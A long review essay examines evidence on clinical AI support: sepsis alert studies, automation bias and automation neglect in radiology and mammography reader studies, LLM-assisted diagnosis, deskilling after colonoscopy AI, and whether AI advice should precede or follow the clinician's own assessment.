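Suppose two patients trigger an alert. One has a fever and an obviously infected wound, so the doctor confirms the alert within minutes and orders an antibiotic she would have ordered anyway. The other is confused and has low blood pressure with no clear source of infection, and the doctors take five hours to work out why. If patients like the second die more often, quick confirmation will be associated with better survival even if the alert changed nothing. Staffing could create the same association, because a doctor on a quiet shift has time to both answer the alert and treat the patient quickly.

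Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if the record captures them. If doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias would run the other way, and the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points. The analysis can't determine the direction of the bias. Patients did better when clinicians agreed with the alert early, but that could be because the alert helped or because it merely identified the easier cases.

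The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in 2026. Clearance allows a company to market a device, but this comparison still doesn't show that the alert reduced deaths.

Boussina and colleagues make a similar comparison in their COMPOSER results. They estimate that an 80-year-old man with certain other characteristics would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. They offer this as a plausible way the alert could have saved lives. But nurses presumably called physicians about the patients who looked most septic, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

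### Did fewer patients die after the alerts began?

The main COMPOSER analysis compares time periods rather than individual responses, so it avoids this problem. It covered 5,065 patients with sepsis before the alert began in December 2022 and 1,152 in the following five months. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% with the alert. A statistical model based on earlier trends predicted 11.4% without it, a difference of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

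More than half of the mortality difference depends on the model's forecast that mortality would have risen without the alert. Actual mortality was 10.3% before the alert and fell by 0.8 points. The forecast is reasonable, because the five months ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But nobody can check it, because there was no comparison hospital without the alert during those months. Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the other site, which takes the most complex cases.

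Boussina and colleagues also didn't examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so they would have missed any unnecessary antibiotics that nurses and physicians gave in response to false alerts.

A larger study in England found that results varied between hospital groups. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) examined deaths among 607,980 patients with infections that can lead to sepsis. Its summary refers to four trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals, but the detailed mortality results cover three. Only one had a significant overall fall in deaths after the researchers accounted for earlier trends and the mix of patients. The odds of death there fell by 14% (5% to 21%) when the alert began. That trust's alert used blood tests as well as vital signs, which may have made it more useful, but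 deaths there had also been rising beforehand, so the trust may just have had more room to improve.

In the other two trusts, mortality fell among older patients but not younger ones. One of these trusts had introduced a paper screening form rather than a digital alert, which suggests that at least some of the benefit can come from getting staff to check for sepsis systematically, whether on paper or on screen. To check their method, the researchers also looked at patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, whom a sepsis tool shouldn't affect, and found no similar fall in deaths.

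### What the randomized trials add

SCREEN is by far the larger of the two randomized trials, with 60,055 patients in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start without the alert and groups of wards switch it on one at a time, in random order. Before a ward switched, the software ran without showing alerts, so the researchers knew which patients would have triggered one.

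In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). These results can both be right because the two groups of patients differed. In a stepped-wedge trial, the patients with the alert are mostly the later ones, and many of them came during the COVID pandemic. About 11.8% of the alert group had COVID at admission, against 5.2% of the comparison group, and more had weakened immune systems. If the alert group would otherwise have had a higher death rate, similar death rates would imply that the alert helped.

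The adjustment is therefore justified, but the whole benefit depends on it. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, partly for this reason. Staff also acknowledged about 12% of the alerts for patients in the comparison group, and this contamination probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

Some outcomes got worse with the alert, also after adjustment:

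- Kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, began in 4.5% of patients with the alert and 3.6% without it.
- Emergency resuscitation calls occurred for 1.0% and 0.6%.
- New infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, occurred in 0.6% and 0.5%.

Greater antibiotic use is a plausible explanation for the last of these, since 81% of flagged patients in the alert group received new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72% of those flagged silently. However, fewer patients in the alert group needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. The pandemic may account for some of the apparent harm. But if the adjustment failed to remove the pandemic's effect on resuscitation calls and dialysis, it may not have removed the effect on deaths either, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the adjusted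 harms and still accept the adjusted benefit.

The pager trial had a more straightforward design, randomizing individual patients to a live or silent alert during the same period. Besides the similar rates of new antibiotic orders, it found no difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay, even though the alert's PPV was 61%, far higher than any of the figures for the Epic model. The main reason seems to be that 66% of patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired. When the researchers asked doctors about confirmed cases, the doctors often said that the alert hadn't picked up a real change in the patient's condition.

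The trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had planned to include 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee stopped randomization after 1,123 so that every eligible patient could have the alert. The message also had no room for a recommendation. Still, the result shows why PPV alone is a poor guide to an alert's value. A sepsis alert can be right most of the time and change nothing if doctors have usually already recognized sepsis in the patients it correctly flags.

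### Nurse or physician?

The San Diego team sent the alerts to nurses mainly because an alert appeared only when someone opened the chart, and nurses opened charts more often than emergency physicians, who might have 15 to 20 patients at once. Spreading the alerts among many nurses also kept the burden low, at about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Each physician would have received more, because there were fewer physicians.

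This arrangement has a drawback similar to having a pharmacist screen drug alerts. A nurse who chose "no infection suspected" silenced the alert for eight hours, and some of those patients turned out to have sepsis. The physician would not have known that the model had flagged them unless someone else noticed. Nurses also usually need a physician to order treatment, so every true alert requires a second conversation.

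Sending the alert to both nurses and physicians avoids relying on one person's judgment, but it can duplicate work. At Penn State, 27 of the 80 trainees said nurses had contacted them about alerts, in addition to the pop-ups they received themselves. In SCREEN, which alerted both groups, nurses and physicians acknowledged alerts at almost the same rate, so acknowledgment rates give no reason to prefer alerting one group over the other.

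Experience may matter as much as profession. In interviews by Honeyford and colleagues at three NHS trusts, staff said alerts were less useful to people with more sepsis training and on units with many senior doctors. Less experienced staff said an alert gave them more confidence to investigate and to call someone senior. The interviews also suggested alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available day and night. If so, the best recipient depends on who is on duty and how quickly they can get help.

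None of these studies gave the same alert to nurses in one group and physicians in another. The SEPTIC trial randomizes nurse and prescriber alerts, so it is much better suited to answer this question.

### What changed along with the alert

These hospitals usually made other changes when they switched on an alert. Before launch, the San Diego team surveyed nurses about their needs, held education sessions and had physicians review the model's output while its alerts were silent. Afterward it gave nurses frequent feedback. In the pager trial, staff had a written protocol and training, and nurses could order blood cultures themselves. SCREEN added a structured sepsis assessment to the record. A fall in deaths could come from any of these changes, or from staff thinking about sepsis more often.

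Comparing one deployment with another doesn't solve this. Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with the Epic model and suggests that a major reason TREWS performed better is that nurses and doctors helped design it. That may be true, but Mirugwe acknowledges that the systems also differed in training data, in what they were designed to predict and in institutional support. In addition, the critical studies of Epic's model measured its predictions, while the TREWS analysis measured what happened to patients after doctors agreed with its alerts.

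SCREEN's silent alerts come closest to isolating the effect of showing the alert, but staff who saw the alert also had the new assessment and treatment prompts. To measure the display's own effect, a hospital would have to keep the model, threshold, staffing and training the same and randomize only who receives the alert or how it appears, as the Vanderbilt trial did with its pop-up and icon.

We also learn little about clinicians' judgment from these studies. The TREWS and COMPOSER analyses were restricted to patients with sepsis, so they can show how often clinicians accepted a correct alert, but not how often they rightly rejected a false one. Most alerts are false at the PPVs reported for COMPOSER and the Epic model. Hospitals would also need to follow patients who had false alerts, and record what the clinician thought before the alert appeared, to know whether the alert had improved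 a decision or only prompted more treatment.

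## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

Most of the evidence on both errors comes from reader studies of medical images, where a biopsy or years of follow-up can establish whether a patient had cancer.

### Cancers the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme interpreted the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The system marked suspicious regions that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases the system got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 60, and in another 14 it marked something in a woman who didn't have cancer.

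On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone and only five or six with the software. But on the mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women alone and five or six with the software.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that may help explain why false marks would make readers more accurate. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked a region for recall when reading without the software. Only two did so when they could see the software's three marks, which had scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the others.

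The unaided reading always came first, so readers may also have recalled fewer women the second time for some unrelated reason, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. But Alberdi and colleagues had seen a similar drop in sensitivity with older software, using separate groups of readers. When the software missed a cancer, readers who used it recognized the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

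Eye tracking gives only a partial explanation. In the cases with missed cancers, readers fixated on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. However, a typical reading took 25 to 34 seconds, so the difference is only about one fixation per mammogram. It probably can't account for so many missed cancers by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. (AuntMinnie reports that individual fixations were also shorter in these cases, but the researchers' abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the cases with false marks.)

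Marks on an image may also change where readers look. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support spent longer looking at lesions and viewed less of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, but viewing less of the breast is safe only if the software has marked the right places.

### Why a missing mark can mislead more than a false one

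A reader can check a false mark by inspecting one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that the software was right to leave it unmarked, and nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

Readers will also learn from using the software to trust an unmarked image. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The software marks 54 of the 60, and 994 of the 9,940 women without cancer. Only about 5% of the marked women have cancer, so readers learn to doubt the marks. Among the 8,952 unmarked women, six have cancer, or about 1 in 1,500. A reader who trusts an unmarked image will almost always be right, and may not learn of a mistake for years.

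The same example shows why the drop from 71% to 39% doesn't measure the software's overall harm. At those rates, readers would find about four of the six unmarked cancers without the software and about two with it. The marks would make up the difference if they raised detection of the other 54 cancers by about four percentage points.

Results from live screening suggest the gains from AI support can outweigh the losses. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two people. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared two whole screening processes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's marks. Readers may still have missed some cancers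 they would have caught alone, but the AI-supported process caught more in total.

### A box around the lesion and a record in the file

False alarms can also mislead radiologists badly. In a chest X-ray experiment in Rhode Island, radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same 90 images in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had actually chosen the AI results. They labeled four patients with lung cancer "normal" and eight patients without it "abnormal", and gave correct results for the other 78.

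The three AI sessions differed in whether the researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In the last session, the display also put a box around the suspicious region whenever the AI result was "abnormal".

| Response to wrong AI results | No AI | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when AI result was "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
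| Unneeded scans when AI result was "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

In this study, the two kinds of wrong advice raised errors by similar amounts, up to 30 to 35 points each. The difference from the mammography study may come from the display, since a radiologist can't easily check the word "abnormal" when it applies to a whole image. But even with a box, radiologists ordered unneeded scans far more often than they did without AI, so we shouldn't assume false marks are harmless in general.

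Compared with keeping the result and showing no box, showing the box significantly reduced only missed cancers, and deleting the result significantly reduced only unneeded scans. These differences are based on very few decisions. The analysis covered five radiologists, so each session had only 20 readings of the four missed cancers, and the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The box session also always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the images three times.

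It is also unclear how the box would have helped with missed cancers, because no box appeared on those images. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for the images without one. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A radiologist may hesitate to contradict an AI result that will stay in the file, where anyone could later see the disagreement. But a hospital has good reason not to delete AI results, since it needs them to find out how often its clinicians were right to disagree.

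### Wrong answers from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

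Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the three altered cases would be about 28 points.

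In the trial, training did not make the physicians immune to errors, even though they were free to ignore the advice. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without the model. A physician who spotted an error would still have had to work out the diagnosis without the help the other group received. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from missing that help rather than from automation bias.

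No single rate describes how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because studies measure it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, with and without AI. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which counts only wrong advice that overturned a judgment the expert had made correctly alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own assessment and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterward. The tasks also differed, and an expert may find a planted error easier or harder to recognize than one a real system would make.

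Aubreville found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it did appear to make the resulting errors larger.

### When radiologists give right advice too little weight

Clinicians also lose accuracy by keeping their wrong answers. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians kept about 36% of their wrong answers after receiving right advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases in Stanford's health system. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The radiologists gave their own on a slider and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these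 conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move toward the AI's predictions. AI assistance helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was uncertain, but it did roughly as much harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

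Unfamiliarity with the system is at most part of the explanation. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example cases and figures on the AI's accuracy, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Afterward, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit the results. In their account, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own (automation neglect). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

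### Counting the same evidence twice

The second mistake, treating overlapping evidence as independent, is more dangerous because it can make a decision worse than it would have been without any advice. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people made only the first mistake, AI advice would still improve their decisions, though by less than it could.

In an invented example, a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. She multiplies the odds by four to get 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. She treats only when the chance is above 50%, so she doesn't treat this patient.

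Now she sees an AI prediction that also favors pneumonia by a factor of four. If the AI detected only the same shadow, its prediction adds no new evidence, and her estimate should stay at 31%. If she multiplies by four again, she counts the shadow twice, gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and treats the patient, even though she and the AI both interpreted the shadow correctly.

If the AI had instead found separate evidence, such as a subtle change elsewhere in the lung, 64% would be correct. The table also includes a radiologist who gives the AI's prediction half weight by multiplying by the square root of four.

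| Estimated chance of pneumonia | AI detected the same shadow | AI found separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 31% | 64% |
| Full weight, treated as independent | 64% | 64% |
| Half weight, treated as independent | 47% | 47% |

If she gives the AI's estimate half weight, she makes the right decision when it was based on the same shadow she saw, but fails to treat the patient when it was based on something new. No fixed weight gives the correct estimate in both situations, because the right weight depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but a probability alone doesn't show which features of the X-ray it was based on. Urging clinicians to trust the AI more would therefore fix some errors and create others.

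Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. This conclusion follows from their data, but it is a strong one to draw from brief use of one academic model that reported only probabilities. They also estimate that radiologists with AI would be the best option for many more cases if they combined the information correctly, so better training or a better display could change the conclusion.

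### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, but not nearly enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned standard risk categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

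| Radiologists | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in most of those cases. The drop in accuracy combines the loss of helpful advice with the effect of misleading advice, as in the language-model trial. Aubreville also found that more experienced pathologists depended less on AI. However, the readers in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues were experienced too, and their sensitivity on missed cancers still fell by nearly half.

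Specialist training had a similar, moderate effect in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays, two of which came with wrong advice. On those two X-rays, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

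Two cases are too few to show that the radiologists who got both wrong, whom Gaube and colleagues call "susceptible", differ from the others. The radiologists were wrong in about half of these cases overall. If each had a 50% chance of error every time, a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would get both wrong.

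In one study, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but the label did not affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Clinicians who say they distrust AI may therefore be just as easily misled by it.

In a separate analysis of 140 radiologists, apparently from the same experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe, years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit from AI. AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. Radiologists benefited more on cases where the AI's prediction was closer to the truth.

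Regression to the mean largely explains why the weakest radiologists appeared to gain the most from AI. Someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better on a second reading, with or without help. When the researchers measured unaided skill on some cases and the benefit of AI on others, the association between lower skill and greater benefit was no longer statistically significant.

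These findings are compatible with the protective effect of experience. A radiologist who relies less on AI will avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its corrections, and these effects can cancel out. The result may also depend on the task. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after the eye-tracking results, in which AI brought general radiologists' detection of breast cancer closer to that of specialists.

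### Does regular use weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its mistakes. The most prominent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centers then used the software only on randomly selected days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

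The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

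Because the schedule was random, doctors probably did not save the software for difficult patients. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomized, and the study included no centers without AI, so detection may have been falling anyway. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences between the periods could explain some of it.

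The consequences for patients are also unclear. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight afterward.

The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to a screen that highlighted polyps for them. Losing their skill in three months would be surprising after decades of experience. Another published letter cites work by Troya and colleagues, who found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the bowel wall when they had AI assistance. If this habit persists when the software is off, it might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

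Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors leave a task to a reliable tool and focus on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. The original study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it can't confirm this explanation.

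In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials. They also raise the possibility that doctors in earlier trials performed worse than usual when the software was off. If so, those trials would have exaggerated the benefit of AI, which raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points in 20 randomized trials compared with colonoscopy without it.

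A study with longer follow-up was more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues tracked detection rates over three years among endoscopists who had used such software, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and specialists commenting on the results called them reassuring. This study was also observational, so neither result is conclusive.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the software switched off. A hospital that always leaves the software on has no unaided results to compare, so it could not detect a decline.

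## Should AI advice come before or after the clinician's own assessment?

An interface can show the AI's advice before the clinician decides ("AI first") or only after the clinician has given an answer ("AI second"). "AI first" here includes displays that show the advice at the same time as the X-ray or case notes.

The main worry about showing AI advice first is anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgments toward it. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 80%" before looking at the X-ray may search for signs of pneumonia and stop once she finds some. The main worry about showing it second is that people dislike reopening a decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons from psychology. People protect effort they have already invested and look for evidence that confirms their decision. Returning to a finished case also takes mental effort,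 as does returning to a task after an interruption. Clinicians might therefore spend time reading late advice and still discount it, whether it is right or wrong.

If both worries are justified, clinicians who see the AI's advice first will correct more of their own errors but also give up more right answers. Experiments with laypeople don't settle which order is better. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people predicted slightly better when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, another in which doing so made them rely less on wrong advice, and a third that found no difference.

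### Physicians who diagnosed first

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while diagnosing cases. Some saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some saw it after making an initial diagnosis, and some had no AI. Physicians who saw the advice after their initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least.

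The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. If people discount late advice, we would expect the opposite. Yin and colleagues attribute the result to these physicians using the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasoning.

An earlier think-aloud study, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), supports part of this explanation. In experiments with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, participants often made wrong decisions because they failed to monitor their own reasoning while assessing the AI's advice. A physician who already has a diagnosis can at least compare it with the AI's. However, explaining one's reasoning aloud may encourage careful thought, so the benefit could be smaller for a doctor working silently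 in a busy clinic.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Fogliato and colleagues found that people gave less weight to AI advice when it came after their own assessment. They assigned 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company either to see the AI results from the start (11 people) or to reveal them only after assessing the whole image (8 people). Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. The software gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more.

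After seeing the software's results, the AI-second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. The total is low partly because most of their answers already agreed with the software, but they also changed only about 5% of the answers that disagreed.

| Veterinary radiologists | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked present when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
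| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows on accuracy cover only findings that the researchers expected radiologists to agree on. For the other findings, the "right" answer was less certain because it was a majority vote among 10 to 13 radiologists.

The red triangle seems to have caused much of the anchoring. With AI first, the share of findings that radiologists marked as present jumped 28 percentage points, from 20% when the software's confidence was just below the 60% threshold to 48% when it was just above. With AI second, the jump was 15 points (from 25% to 40%). Since that group hardly changed its answers after seeing the triangles, most of its jump must reflect differences between the X-rays. That leaves roughly 13 of the 28 points for the triangle itself. The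 anchoring was mostly on minor findings. The two groups marked flagged findings that needed immediate care about equally often (67% and 65%).

Overall accuracy was almost the same with AI first (91%) and AI second (90%). But only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. Overall accuracy is therefore too crude to show much about the effect of order.

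The table shows that, with AI advice first, radiologists were two points more accurate when the software was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the advice first improves overall accuracy whenever the software is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this software was right on 94% of all findings. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact break-even point isn't reliable. But the calculation shows how giving the advice first can produce more correct answers overall while making clinicians worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

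The AI-second radiologists also liked the software less. They found it useful less often, and although this difference could be due to chance, it grew from less than 10 points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five. Clinicians who find late advice useless may stop reading it.

Showing AI advice first may have had another advantage. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the software had not flagged, those who got the advice first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who got it second. Disagreeing with the software may have made them doubt themselves in a useful way, although some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

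### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. With AI first, they pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering. With AI second, they answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical references, pasted in the case and their answers, and then had to decide whether to keep or revise each answer. In both groups, the model could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticizing each one.

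Physicians who assessed the case before seeing the AI's advice averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the advice. Part of that improvement may come from looking at the case again. Physicians who saw the advice first scored 85%, and the model scored 87% by itself.

The two orders did not differ significantly in overall score (3.0 percentage points in favor of AI first, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). These decisions matter most to a patient, but they accounted for only 4 of the 19 points available per case, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. This was one of several secondary outcomes, and the statistical test did not account for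 each physician contributing several cases. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians did not ignore AI advice that came after their own assessment. Once they had seen it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's answer

The AI-second group had a further disadvantage, because the physician's answers influenced the model's advice. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. In the AI-second group, the model's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers. To see how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers compared physicians' diagnoses with the lists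 the model had produced for the AI-first group, before it had seen any physician's answers. All three diagnoses appeared in only 3% of those lists.

Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 60% of the time. An independent AI lists that diagnosis in 90% of the cases where the diagnosis is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. If the AI lists it, the chance that the physician is right rises to 82%. If the AI leaves it out, the chance falls to 18%, which is a strong reason to reconsider. But if the AI lists whatever diagnosis the physician typed, its agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 60%. The physician may still feel more confident, and will rarely get a warning.

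In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. They gave the models each case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, and with a misleading list that left it out. Compared with the case alone, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with the expert's list, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading list. Some of the gain must come from copying, since the expert's list contained the right diagnosis.

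The effect varied greatly between models. The misleading list lowered the figure by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely changed it for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting, which uses more computation before answering. The misleading input also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that raters judged could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 11%. A newer model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped in the three models where researchers tried it.

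A simpler remedy is to have the AI analyze the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and to hide the analysis until the clinician has decided. The clinician still sees the advice second, but their answer can't influence it. Everett's trial didn't test this, because the physicians who saw the advice second had already given the AI their answers, which influenced its advice. Independent advice might have worked better.

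### Late advice as a challenge to experts

Late advice may also provoke resistance if it contradicts an expert. *The Devil's Advocate* reports a randomized crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Each physiatrist tried both conditions, which reduces the effect of differences between individuals.

The best order depended on how difficult the case was. When AI advice came after their own assessment, physiatrists reflected more and did better on cases of medium difficulty, but could do worse on difficult ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to a threat to professional identity. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis sees more clearly when the advice contradicts it, and may resist the advice to protect her standing as an expert, particularly if she is senior. Showing the advice first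 reduced this resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

Identity may not fully explain the finding. Doctors usually put more effort into difficult cases, so they may be reluctant to abandon their conclusions for the reasons Fogliato and colleagues list, which apply to anyone. Even so, the finding is a problem for the idea that showing AI advice second is safer, because doctors often most need a second opinion on difficult cases.

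### Concurrent and second readers

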